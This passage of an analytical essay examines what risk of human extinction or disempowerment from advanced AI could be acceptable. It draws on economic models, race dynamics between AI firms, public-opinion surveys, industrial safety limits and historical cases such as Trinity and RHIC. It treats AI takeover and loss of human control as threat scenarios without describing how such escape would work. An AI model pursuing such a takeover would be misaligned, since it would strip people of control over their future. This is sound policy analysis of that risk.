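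With Jones's value of life, the limit rises from 0.28% to about 16%. Someone might defend the 0.28% limit by arguing that the value of a statistical life understates how bad extinction would be. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from people's ordinary aversion to risk, so it needs a separate argument.

Their 16% limit also depends on there being no option between slow growth and an AI takeover. If AI that stayed under human control could safely deliver 10% growth, the limit would fall to about 5%. As with Hansson's criterion, comparing a gamble only with the least attractive alternative makes it look better than it is.

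### The people who would actually decide

No social planner exists, and Growiec and Prettner expect that a few people, such as political leaders or the heads of leading AI companies, will decide whether to deploy the technology. They think these people's careers and public appearances suggest an exceptionally low aversion to existential risk, and that competition may also push them to gamble. At the lowest risk aversion in their paper, 0.7, a planner facing the same growth and discount rates would accept any risk short of certain extinction. If such people decide, humanity will act as if it were far more willing to gamble than the average person is.

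In slides for a 2025 talk, Jones also asked whether entrepreneurs have low risk aversion, but by his rule that can't be the whole explanation. Even someone with logarithmic utility would refuse to start an AI with a 1% yearly risk if they already consumed 55 times the US average, or about $2.2 million a year. A billionaire who still wanted to start it would have to think the risk was lower, expect his own wealth to grow much faster than 10% a year, or value something other than consumption, such as a longer life or a place in history.

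### Why people may fear a shared death more

Jones's planner is indifferent between an event that kills a random 10% of people and a 10% chance that everyone dies, because each person's chance of dying is the same. He concedes that many people feel differently, and that their view could lower the highest acceptable risk.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, suggest why people might be more averse to a risk of human extinction than to an equal risk of their own death. A purely selfish person should treat the two risks alike, since either would end her life. Someone who also cares about her descendants can partly insure against her own death by having children, but no family can insure itself against extinction. Suppose each person has a 1% yearly chance of dying and humanity has a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction. The selfish person discounts the future at about 1.1% a year,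 while a family whose births replace its deaths discounts it at only 0.1%. They also expect evolution to have made people more averse to shared risks than to equal individual ones.

They also conclude that people who come to believe humanity may not last should become more impatient, and so less willing to invest in preventing extinction. This is plausible for a danger that nobody can reduce. Someone who expects an unavoidable asteroid strike has less reason to pay for protection against other disasters in the next century. But if spending can reduce the danger, a higher risk also makes that spending more valuable.

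### Paying to reduce the risk

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, estimates this second effect. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's economic output per person in the United States. Spread over two decades, that amount would justify spending about 5% of GDP a year, if the spending eliminated the risk. Jones notes that during the Covid-19 pandemic the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

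Since nobody knows how much spending would reduce the risk, Jones ran ten million simulations. He drew the initial extinction risk from between 0% and 2%, and also varied how much of it spending could remove and how effective each dollar was. In his central case, spending a whole year's GDP would only cut the risk from 1% to 0.75%. Even so, the best level of spending averaged 8% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two thirds of the simulations and zero in a third. When he drew the initial risk from between 0% and 10%, the average rose to 21%. Jones placed no value on future generations in these simulations. The results depend on the ranges he chose, which aren't measurements.

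Growiec and Prettner find an even greater willingness to pay. Their planner with logarithmic utility would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. This is less extreme than it sounds, because in an economy growing by 30% a year it would put consumption about seven years behind where it would otherwise be.

Taking a risk below the break-even level can still be a mistake if safety work would soon lower it, as in Bostrom's model of delay. Jones says that calculations like those in his first paper apply once the risk can't be lowered any further.

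### A fixed limit instead of an optimum

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) examines what it would cost to keep the monthly risk below a fixed ceiling of about 1% without delaying any AI milestone by more than a year, rather than looking for the best level of risk. Gan defines catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control, with or without deaths. In the model, development at full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, a figure Gan takes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

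In Gan's main plan, a company first puts all of its computing power into safety research. It then follows its original development path. By then it has many more computers, so development needs a smaller share of them, and the rest go to more safety research. This plan cuts the chance of catastrophe to 8%, but customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years.

However, a plan can meet both guarantees only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as the model's central estimate, and nobody has measured that productivity. Gan also does not measure lost services and lost control in the same units. This avoids the dispute over the value of a life but leaves open whether 8% is acceptable.

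### Competition between companies

Jones's planner can decline to build a dangerous system, but a company with rivals may be unable to prevent one from being built. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). When enough firms compete, they keep racing even though building AGI has a negative expected value for them. Splitting the same resources among more firms also makes disaster more likely, because each puts more into speed.

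Suppose a firm values winning without a disaster at 1 and a disaster at −100, and any firm that wins has a 2% chance of causing one. The expected value of winning is 0.98 − 2, or about −1, so the firm would prefer that nobody built the system. But if a rival will build it anyway, dropping out leaves the firm with the same 2% risk and no chance of winning.

A company's decision to go ahead is therefore poor evidence that the risk is worth taking, as is an insider's willingness to stay in the job. A limit that every firm had to obey could leave all of them better off.

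### What the calculations leave out

None of these models includes consent. The main results also leave out distribution, because they use average or total consumption. Growiec and Prettner describe a way to give inequality extra weight but don't use it in their calculations.

The models account poorly for disempowerment. Jones considers only extinction. Growiec and Prettner include permanent disempowerment in their definition of doom, but in their calculations, every disaster ends all well-being. Well-being in both models depends only on consumption, so neither gives any weight to self-government.

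Future people count in these models, but discounting can reduce their weight to almost nothing. In another of Growiec and Prettner's scenarios, with a risk aversion of 1.5 and the same growth and discount rates as before, the planner would accept certain extinction if it came at least 196 years after the takeover. A 3% discount rate gives everything after that date 0.28% of the weight of the whole future. With logarithmic utility, the minimum delay falls to 42 years, within the lifetime of most children alive at the takeover.

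Relative risk aversion may also be the wrong measure of how people feel about extinction. Economists estimate it from ordinary choices, such as how much people work and save. Growiec and Prettner warn that their formula uses one number for both people's wish to even out their consumption over time and humanity's willingness to risk its existence, and that one number may not fit both. Someone might agree that each doubling of income adds the same amount to her well-being and still refuse a one-in-three chance of extinction because she gives the worst outcome extra weight. Other formulas separate attitudes to risk from attitudes to time, but Growiec and Prettner leave applying them to future research.

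## How people accept chosen and imposed risks, and what surveys say about AI

Economists infer attitudes to risk from ordinary choices, such as which jobs people take. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr applied a similar method to society as a whole, treating US records of accidental deaths as evidence of how much danger the public would accept. He concluded that people accept risks roughly 1,000 times greater when they choose them than when they don't. By that ratio, a person who would accept a 1% risk of death to pursue her own goal would accept only a 0.001% risk imposed by an AI company.

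### Starr's factor of 1,000

Starr estimated each activity's risk of death and its benefit in dollars per person. As Otway and Cohen (1975) explain in *Revealed Preferences*, he then drew one line through the voluntary activities and another through the involuntary ones. On both lines, the accepted risk seemed to rise with the cube of the benefit, so people would accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit. For the same benefit, the accepted risk was about 1,000 times higher for voluntary activities than for involuntary ones.

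Starr based his line for involuntary activities on only four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. He assigned no benefit to natural hazards, so their position on the benefit scale was arbitrary. Many people would also say that they choose to drive, which would make motor vehicles a voluntary risk. Otway and Cohen left out natural hazards and fitted new lines to the rest of Starr's data. In their fits, risk rose with about the sixth power of the benefit for involuntary activities, but with less than the square for voluntary ones. The new lines crossed, so there was no constant ratio between chosen and imposed risks.

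The result also depends heavily on how one values the benefits. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person, based on how much the economy might shrink without it. Otway and Cohen pointed out that electric utilities' output was worth only about $100 per person. By Starr's cube rule, a benefit one tenth as large justifies one thousandth of the risk. With the lower value, electricity would have fallen on the line for voluntary activities and would no longer have contributed to the gap.

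Even perfect accident records would show only which risks people tolerated, and those people may have misjudged the danger or had no safer option. Otway and Cohen still thought that being able to control or avoid a danger is important to whether people accept it. Starr was probably right that people are stricter about imposed risks, but his factor of 1,000 is too unreliable for calculating a limit for the public from a limit for volunteers.

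### Choice, dread and scale

Researchers can also ask people directly. In *How Safe is Safe Enough?* (1978), the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues questioned members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands about 30 activities and technologies, from skiing to nuclear power. In *What makes risk acceptable?* (2016), Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013.

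In both studies, some participants scored each activity for its risk of death and others for its benefit to society. Everyone then said whether the current risk was acceptable and, if not, how many times safer the activity would have to be. They also rated each risk on nine scales, including how voluntary it was, how much people dreaded it, and whether it killed people one at a time or in large numbers.

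In 1978, respondents said in half of their judgements that an activity should be safer, and in only 40% that its risk was acceptable. This is a problem for Starr's method, because these people were living with many risks they thought were too high.

The activities that people dreaded in 1978 also tended to get higher risk scores, with a correlation of 0.64 (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship). The correlation between voluntariness and risk scores was only 0.08. The low correlation doesn't refute Starr, since someone can think mountain climbing is very dangerous and still accept the risk.

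According to *Facts and Fears* (2009), a short blog summary, a later study by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein found that people's acceptance of an activity's risks was more closely related to its perceived benefits than to whether it was voluntary. The study also suggested that people may want strict standards for involuntary risks because many of them, such as nuclear accidents, could kill large numbers of people at once. In *Perceived Risk, Dread, and Benefits*, Gregory and Mendelsohn (1993) reanalysed a data set from the same three psychologists and found that expected deaths, catastrophic potential and effects on future generations all influenced how risky people thought an activity was. Dread was not correlated with expected deaths.

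In 2013, voluntariness did matter. Fox-Glassman and Weber found that each step towards "involuntary" on a seven-point scale added about 10 points to an activity's risk score, after allowing for the other eight characteristics. Average scores ranged from 17 to 77. Dread no longer had a clear effect of its own. But the effects of nine overlapping characteristics are hard to separate with only 30 activities. People usually also felt unable to control the involuntary risks, and the risks they dreaded were often ones that could kill many people at once.

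The table shows some of the 2013 results. The last column comes from the 33 people who had scored the activities for risk.

| Activity | Involuntary (1–7) | Kills many at once (1–7) | Dread (1–7) | Risk score | How many times safer it should be |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handguns | 2.8 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 77 | 1.1 |
| Nuclear power | 5.1 | 6.0 | 5.3 | 64 | 2.5 |
| Smoking | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 56 | 1.0 |
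| Motor vehicles | 3.0 | 4.1 | 2.6 | 50 | 7.9 |
| Commercial aviation | 2.9 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 34 | 0.7 |
| Skiing | 1.6 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 29 | 12.1 |

An activity's perceived risk poorly predicted how much safer people wanted it to be. Handguns had the highest risk score of all 30 activities, but participants were nearly satisfied with the current risk. They would have accepted commercial aviation being about 1.4 times riskier, although they thought it more likely than anything else on the list to kill many people at once. Skiing was the most voluntary activity, and they wanted it to be 12 times safer. With so few participants, odd answers like this may be mostly noise.

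People would probably see advanced AI as very risky because a disaster would be involuntary, hard for any individual to control and deadly on a huge scale. These studies can't show which of those features would matter most. A fair vote might reassure many people if their main objection were the lack of choice, but it would do much less if their main objection were the scale of the possible disaster.

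### How people judge extinction

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that a war that killed everyone would be far worse than one that killed 99% of people, because extinction would also end humanity's future. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), the psychologists Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested whether other people agree. Their experiments involved about 2,500 people, drawn from the British and American public and from British students.

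One study asked participants to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Participants thought that humanity should prevent extinction, but most did not see it as uniquely bad. They saw a bigger difference between no catastrophe and 80% dead than between 80% dead and extinction. That makes sense if they were comparing death tolls, because with today's population, the 80% catastrophe would kill about 6.6 billion people and extinction would kill about 1.7 billion more.

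More people judged extinction uniquely bad when an animal species died out instead of humans, when the catastrophe caused less direct harm, or when researchers prompted them to think about long-term consequences. People also judged it uniquely bad if humanity would otherwise have a utopian future. Schubert and his colleagues concluded that people usually focus on the immediate death and suffering.

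These findings suggest that the risk of extinction people would accept depends on what they have in mind, though they don't show what that risk is. Someone thinking only of people alive today might accept a higher risk than she would after considering future generations. Growiec and Prettner expect people to fear a risk of shared death more than an equal risk of dying alone, but the experiments don't settle this because the catastrophes in them killed different numbers of people.

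### How likely people think an AI disaster is

Surveys about AI can measure how likely people think a disaster is, what they want governments to do, or what risk they would accept. A person's answer to one of these questions doesn't imply a particular answer to the others. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 20% might think the possible benefits are worth it, while someone who puts it at 0.1% might want development to stop.

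In June 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 2,407 US adults how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. After adjusting the answers to represent the population, it estimated a median answer of 15% and a mean of 26%. The most common answer was about 1%, and it estimated that about 13% of adults would say exactly zero.

These estimates didn't seem to trouble most people much. About 68% of adults worried "only a little bit" or less about AI's negative effects in their daily lives. Some may have seen no point in worrying about what they couldn't control. Others may have picked a number without believing it as they would believe a doctor's estimate of their own chance of dying.

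The form of the question also seems to matter. In an earlier survey, Rethink Priorities offered verbal options instead of asking for a percentage, and an estimated 66% of adults considered extinction from AI "not at all likely". In an April 2023 YouGov poll, 44% of adult citizens said that AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. The surveys used different samples and questions, so the differences between their results don't show that public opinion changed rapidly.

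YouGov also found that 46% of people were very or somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race, compared with 66% for nuclear weapons and 53% for a pandemic. Among people who often used AI tools, 63% were concerned about AI, compared with 37% of those who never used them. The poll can't show whether using AI makes people worry or whether people who follow the subject are more likely both to use AI and to worry about it.

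Many people haven't thought much about the subject, and their views may change quickly when they do. At the Harvard book talk, Kestin and Soares found that 60% of attendees who had heard only a little about the arguments raised their estimates of the risk afterwards, and none lowered them. They also became more confident in their answers. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. The groups were small, but the results suggest that a poll of people new to the topic may not predict what they would think after an hour's discussion.

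### What people want done

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities estimated that 59% of US adults agreed and 26% disagreed. Kestin and Soares report that 70% of voters agreed with the same wording in a national poll the next month. They also cite a 2024 survey in which about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed.

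People can agree that something is a priority without supporting a particular policy. In April 2023, YouGov asked about a specific policy, a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. In its first poll, 69% of adults supported a pause and 13% opposed one. A few days later, it tried three versions of the question on a new sample.

| Wording | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| A plain question about a pause | 57% | 22% |
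| With technology leaders' warnings | 61% | 19% |
| With the warnings and critics' replies | 60% | 20% |

Adding arguments on either side made little difference. The second wording matched the first poll's, but support for the pause was eight points lower. The new sample, the earlier questions in the survey or the few days between polls may have mattered more than the wording.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published a poll of 2,000 US adults in October 2025. In it, 64% said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Respondents who wanted proof of safety may have had very different standards in mind, from near-certainty to the safety record of commercial aviation. All of these polls took place before Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 brought the issue more attention,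 so opinion may have changed.

In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) put the same questions to 400 registered US voters and 120 AI experts who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. The questions covered 18 AI risks, from privacy problems to the collapse of civilisation. Voters generally thought the risks more likely and more harmful than the experts did, and more often wanted AI development slowed down.

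Voters and experts both considered existential risks less likely than economic or ethical ones but much more harmful if they happened. More than half of each group chose international treaties, intergovernmental organisations and non-governmental organisations to manage the risks. Only about 26% of voters and 15% of experts chose technology companies.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they can't tell whether the experts are complacent or the voters alarmist. Voters may be reacting to vivid threats such as terrorism, while experts may have incentives to play down dangers that their own work creates. The expert sample is weak, because the researchers emailed 8,000 people to recruit those 120. It also doesn't show what staff at the leading AI companies think. No one seems to have asked those employees and a representative sample of the public the same questions about disaster from AI.

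Support for a pause doesn't reveal how much risk people would accept, because people with very different limits can give the same answer. Suppose Maria puts the risk of extinction at 20% and would accept 5%, while Tom puts it at 1% and would accept 0.1%. Both would support a pause to make AI safer. If safety work then cut their estimates by 90%, Maria's would fall to 2% and she would be ready to go ahead. Tom's would fall to 0.1%, right at his limit. If the work only halved their estimates, both would still want to wait.

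### What risk people would accept

No representative survey appears to have measured the highest risk of extinction or disempowerment from AI that people would accept. Häggström's view that most people would refuse even a 1% risk of extinction in return for a very long life is therefore a guess, though it may well be right.

The closest evidence is an informal poll on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people interested in using evidence to do as much good as possible. The median answer for the lowest p(doom) at which developing artificial general intelligence would be unacceptable was 1%. Only five to seven people answered this question, and they chose to take part, so one or two different participants could have changed the median considerably. The result is almost no guide to what the general public thinks.

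The median p(doom) in the same poll was 15%, also from a handful of answers. That is 15 times the median limit on acceptable risk, but the ratio may not match any individual participant's answers, because the person who gave the median estimate may not have given the median limit.

Participants also disagreed about what counts as doom. The options ranged from terrible suffering to a future in which people kept control and every group became much better off, but inequality grew. About 80% of the 21 people who answered did not include disempowerment. A 1% limit on extinction alone is much more permissive than a 1% limit on extinction and disempowerment together.

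One participant would accept a p(doom) of up to 80%, an unusually high limit, but expected most of that probability to be relatively mild disempowerment, with AI quickly solving problems such as poverty and ageing. The definition of p(doom) matters here because someone who read only the 80% might think the participant would accept an 80% chance of everyone dying. The participant also worried that a pause before artificial general intelligence might become permanent, but still wanted a pause once it had arrived.

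Another participant rejected the question, arguing that choosing a limit means choosing what percentage of humanity one is willing to kill in expectation. Even a 0.01% risk of extinction would mean about 830,000 expected deaths. The first participant replied that AI might also save billions of lives, and asked whether the objection was mainly to one group deciding alone, and whether a 33% risk would be acceptable if the United Nations voted for it. This disagreement over who has the right to take the risk would not show up in a survey where people could answer only with a percentage.

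Fischhoff and Slovic's method could be a better starting point. Researchers could ask people how likely they think a particular disaster is, and then how many times safer AI would have to be before they would accept its development. A person who answered 10% and 100 times would accept a risk of up to 0.1%. The survey would also need to describe the benefits, who would receive them and what would happen if development slowed down. People might accept a much higher risk for a treatment that could save their own lives than for a company's profits.

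### Why the answers would be hard to use

A survey of risk tolerance would have to ask about small probabilities, which people find hard to judge. In the United States around 1980, about one car trip in 3.5 million ended in a fatal accident, so wearing a seat belt on any one trip might have seemed pointless. Over 50 years, or about 40,000 trips, the chance of being killed was about 1%. In a pilot study by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, people who considered this lifetime risk were more favourable to seat belts than people who thought about one trip at a time.

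Similarly, people might respond differently to a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction from AI than to a total risk of about 10% over a century, even though the two figures describe the same danger. They might also respond differently to "a 1% chance that everyone dies" than to "83 million expected deaths".

A small change to a question can have a large effect on the answers. Fischhoff and a colleague asked one group how many people die for every 100,000 who catch influenza, and the average answer was 393. They told another group that 80 million people catch it in a normal year and asked how many die. The average answer was 4,800, or six deaths per 100,000 cases. Depending on which question they used, the researchers could have reported that people thought influenza was fairly dangerous or hardly dangerous at all.

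The YouGov results contain a smaller inconsistency. 43% of people said they were concerned about humanity ending for any reason, slightly fewer than were concerned about AI ending it. Yet anyone concerned about AI causing extinction has a reason to be concerned about extinction in general. Naming a cause probably made the danger easier to imagine. But wording doesn't always matter this much, as the similar results for the three pause questions show. Researchers could ask about the same risk in several ways and give more weight to the limits on acceptable risk that change little with the wording.

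Any summary of people's limits would also hide differences between them. Suppose nine people would each accept at most a 0.01% risk and a tenth person would accept up to 50%. Their average limit would be about 5%, or about 500 times what nine of them would accept. The median would be 0.01%, but in a larger and more varied group, about half the people might have limits below the median.

A government might reasonably use the median limit as one guide to a common rule, but people with lower limits would still not have consented to the extra risk. If even one person's limit were zero, there would be no positive level of risk that everyone accepted.

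## Safety limits in other industries and earlier decisions that risked everyone

Regulators have to decide whether to license chemical plants and nuclear reactors without waiting for everyone to agree on an acceptable level of risk. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the UK's workplace safety regulator, publish guidelines on tolerable risks to workers and the public. He thought the guidelines should be based on public opinion, according to the document HSE wrote in response. The limits that followed set numerical caps on the risk one group of people may impose on another.

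### Limits on the risk to one person

HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* divides risks into three levels. A yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, is unacceptable whatever the benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to allow it. A risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable for both. Anything in between is tolerable only if the operator assesses it properly, reviews it from time to time and keeps it "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites with major accident hazards, builds on this framework.

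The limit for workers is ten times higher than the limit for the public. HSE describes the public as people who "have a risk imposed on them" in society's wider interest, though it doesn't defend the exact ratio. Workers have usually chosen the job, earn money from it and can leave, which may not be true of someone who lives beside the plant. A factor of ten is far smaller than the factor of 1,000 that Starr inferred from accident records.

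Few industries come near either limit. HSE derived them from the activities hardest to control and acknowledges that they "rarely bite". In 1999/2000, about 1 in 15,000 British workers in mining, quarrying and offshore oil and gas died at work, and about 1 in 21,000 in construction. Gas fires, explosions and fumes killed about 1 in 1.5 million members of the public a year in the late 1990s.

HSE is stricter when a risk is cheap to avoid. It advises against most new housing near a chemical plant if residents would face a yearly risk of death above 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the public limit. Refusing permission for new houses costs much less than making an existing site safer. By the same reasoning, an AI system that nobody has built should have to meet a stricter limit than one that people already depend on. Patients hoping AI will help find a cure might reply that refusing to build the system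 would harm them.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set its safety goals by comparison with other dangers. The risk that a reactor accident promptly kills an average person living nearby should be no more than 0.1% of that person's risk of dying in other accidents. If one American in 2,000 dies in an accident each year, that limit is 1 in 2 million a year. A similar goal covers deaths from cancer. The goals were a non-binding policy statement, but they influenced later rules.

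The table compares these limits with a 10% risk of extinction over a decade, or about 1.05% a year.

| Limit | Yearly risk of death for one person | How many times higher 1.05% a year is |
|---|---|---|
| UK workers | 1 in 1,000 | About 10 |
| UK public | 1 in 10,000 | 105 |
| New UK housing near a chemical plant | 1 in 100,000 | 1,050 |
| Broadly acceptable in the UK | 1 in 1 million | 10,500 |
| US goal for reactor accidents | About 1 in 2 million | 21,000 |

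Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade is therefore more than 100 times the UK's limit for the public. The AI researchers' median answer in 2023, 5% over a century, is about five times the limit, though it includes disempowerment, which might not kill anyone. To meet the limit, the risk over a decade would have to stay below about 0.1%.

HSE puts the ordinary risk of death at about 1 in 100 a year, averaged over a lifetime, so an extra 1.05% would roughly double it. But advanced AI might also reduce the ordinary risk, whereas a chemical plant can't reduce it much. HSE makes a similar point about electricity, which kills about one person in a million each year but saves many more by providing heat, light and life support.

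HSE counts such benefits only while the risk stays below the upper limit. The limit rests on the idea that everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. Nozick looked for a principled way to decide where to set such a limit and couldn't find one. HSE set its limit by consulting the people affected and following international agreements, which gives it some authority but doesn't prove that it is at the right level.

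### From fifty deaths to eight billion

A limit on each person's risk stays the same however many people share the danger. A 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of human extinction from AI would just meet the UK's limit for the public, but the expected toll would be 830,000 deaths a year.

HSE has a separate limit for accidents that kill many people at once. It considers the risk from a major industrial site intolerable if the estimated chance of an accident killing 50 or more people is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The limit comes from a political judgement about one place, Canvey Island on the Thames, where people lived close to several hazardous installations. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, and ministers decided that the risk, after improvements, was just tolerable.

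The simplest way to extend HSE's rule is to lower the permitted chance in inverse proportion to the number of deaths, so that an accident killing 500 people could be at most a tenth as likely as one killing 50. Extinction would kill 166 million times as many people as an accident killing 50, so the limit would fall from 1 in 5,000 a year to roughly 1 in 830 billion. A risk of 1.05% a year is almost nine billion times higher than that limit.

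The physicist Adrian Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, started from a different British rule and reached a limit about 1,000 times stricter. Guidelines for nuclear waste required operators to keep reducing the risk of serious harm to the most exposed people until it was below 1 in a million a year. Kent treated this as a limit on the chance of killing about five people. He scaled it to the deaths of all six billion people then alive, which gave a limit of 1 in 10^15 a year. Because the guidelines protected future people equally, he then added the 10^17 lives that the Earth might yet support, which lowered the limit to 1 in 10^22 a year.

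The method used to extend a limit to extinction matters as much as the limit itself. If one huge disaster is worse than many small ones with the same total toll, the permitted chance should fall faster than the number of deaths rises. If it fell with the square of the number of deaths, HSE's rule would allow a 1 in 10^20 chance of extinction each year.

None of these figures can be applied directly to AI as the acceptable risk. HSE says its 50-death limit applies directly only to major industrial sites, and may not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush at a sports stadium. Unlike a chemical explosion, extinction would leave nobody to recover or learn from it, which is a reason to set a stricter limit than scaling by the number of deaths would suggest.

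The rules also assume that engineers can estimate how often things fail. Even with records of thousands of valves and pumps, their estimates can be wrong. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), which campaigns for stricter reactor safety, describes two Tennessee nuclear plants with the same design and owner. Engineers first calculated that one was about 13 times more likely to have an accident than the other, but recalculation cut the difference to a factor of two. Superintelligence has no failure records, and nobody could show that its yearly risk was below 1 in 800 billion. Kent cites an estimate that an asteroid ten kilometres across hits the Earth about once in 100 million years, so the natural risk alone may be thousands of times higher than that limit.

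The benefits are different too. An AI system might save a million lives a year and carry a one-in-a-billion yearly risk of extinction. Its expected toll would be about eight deaths a year, but its risk would be over 800 times the extended limit. Banning it would be hard to defend to anyone who counts only people now alive. HSE accepts that what people tolerate may differ between peace and war, so a limit from Canvey Island need not apply when both the risks and the benefits are enormous.

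However, HSE also believes that society finds some hazards unacceptable because their consequences are "too extreme, however small the likelihood". For anyone who counts extinction among those consequences, even a limit of 1 in 800 billion is too permissive.

British regulators have sometimes acted without relying on a calculated risk. In 1967 the UK banned 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen, because nobody could find a way of controlling it that they trusted. After four young people died on a canoeing trip at Lyme Bay in 1993, the government began licensing adventure centres, although the historical risk of death was low. The carcinogen is the closer comparison for AI, since a regulator could refuse a licence to a developer with no reliable means of control without first settling how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe.

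### The Trinity test and Compton's figure

The designers of the atomic bomb were probably the first people to study seriously whether their own work might destroy the world. In July 1942 Robert Oppenheimer gathered leading theorists at Berkeley to assess whether a bomb was feasible, according to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023). One of them, Edward Teller, raised the possibility that the explosion would be hot enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air. The energy released might then heat the surrounding air and cause more fusion until the whole atmosphere burned.

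Oppenheimer was worried enough to travel to Michigan to discuss it with Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* (2023) dates the trip to July 1943. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Enormous Uncertainties*, the historian James Hershberg places the fear in 1942, which fits better with the date of the Berkeley meeting.

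Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, soon found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculation. Teller then worked on the problem with Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin. A reaction can spread only if it produces more energy than it loses, so they compared the energy from fusing nitrogen with the energy the hot air would lose as radiation. To be safe, they made generous assumptions about how hot the air would get and how readily nitrogen would fuse, but the losses were still greater at every temperature. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the summary of their 1946 report, which found a further margin of safety even for bombs much larger than those under consideration.

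The report came out a year after the first bomb test, code-named Trinity, so it doesn't show exactly what the scientists had established beforehand. Kent finds its physics convincing but notes that Konopinski and his colleagues left open a remote chance of the reaction spreading in some more complicated way. They called further work highly desirable, but gave no probability of disaster and nothing from which to calculate one.

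The famous probability comes from a 1959 article in *The American Weekly*, in which the novelist Pearl Buck wrote that Compton had decided to stop the project if the chance of catastrophe was above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* later gave one in three million, and Hershberg gives three in ten million, both about a tenth of Buck's figure.

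Bethe rejected the figure. He wrote that ignition was "simply impossible" and not a matter of probabilities, and thought Buck had misunderstood Compton. But in 2000 he told Kent, through an intermediary, that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head". Nautilus questions how much of the interview took place, because many of Compton's quotes in the article match his 1956 memoir almost word for word. Kent thinks Compton probably did give the figure, since he never corrected an article that made him seem to have gambled with humanity's future.

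Compton's figure of three in a million is almost worthless as an estimate of the danger, but it may show roughly what risk he considered acceptable. If that was his break-even point and he weighed outcomes by their probability, he thought the end of humanity was about 330,000 times as bad as giving up the bomb. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a risk of three in a million also meant about 7,000 expected deaths. This risk is well within the UK's present limit for the risk to one person, but it is about 700,000 times the 50-death limit extended to the world population of the time. A company that accepted a 10% chance of extinction would be accepting a risk about 33,000 times Compton's limit.

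Buck also quoted Compton as saying it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". Taken literally, that would rule out any risk of extinction, even one of three in a million.

Compton and Oppenheimer decided to continue the work while others tried to measure the danger. They feared that Germany would build a bomb first, but Germany surrendered two months before the Trinity test in July 1945. If the danger had been real, the test would have needed a different justification.

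The project's secrecy made it impossible to ask the public. Few people outside it knew about the fear until Buck's article, and the government kept the 1946 report classified until 1973. In Germany, the armaments minister Albert Speer asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a chain reaction might go on indefinitely and got no clear answer. Speer discussed the danger with Hitler, but Germany held back from a full bomb project because its scientists doubted they could finish in time to affect the war.

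### The collider at Brookhaven

The same question came up in public in 1999, when Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was preparing to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC). The machine would smash gold nuclei together at close to the speed of light, and some people worried that the debris could destroy the Earth.

The scenario physicists studied most closely involved strange matter. Ordinary nuclei consist of two kinds of quark, up and down. Strange matter would contain a third kind, and some theorists have suggested that it might be more stable than ordinary matter. If RHIC made a small, negatively charged lump of it, known as a strangelet, the lump could attract nuclei, turn them into more strange matter and keep growing until it had consumed the planet. This would require several unlikely things to be true at once, and most physicists found the theoretical arguments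 against them convincing.

Two groups tried to put an upper limit on the risk without relying on those arguments alone. Busza and colleagues worked on Brookhaven's safety review, and Dar, de Rujula and colleagues did a similar one at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, which planned its own heavy-ion experiments. Both used the fact that cosmic rays have caused violent collisions throughout the universe for billions of years. If such collisions produced deadly strangelets, the Moon would probably have turned into strange matter long ago, and astronomers would see far more stars exploding.

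The table gives some of the resulting bounds for RHIC's planned ten years of operation, and the expected deaths if the risk equaled each bound, assuming a world population of six billion.

| Calculation | Highest risk left open | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Busza and colleagues, first version, weakest bound | 1 in 10,000 | 600,000 |
| Busza and colleagues, revised, weakest bound | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
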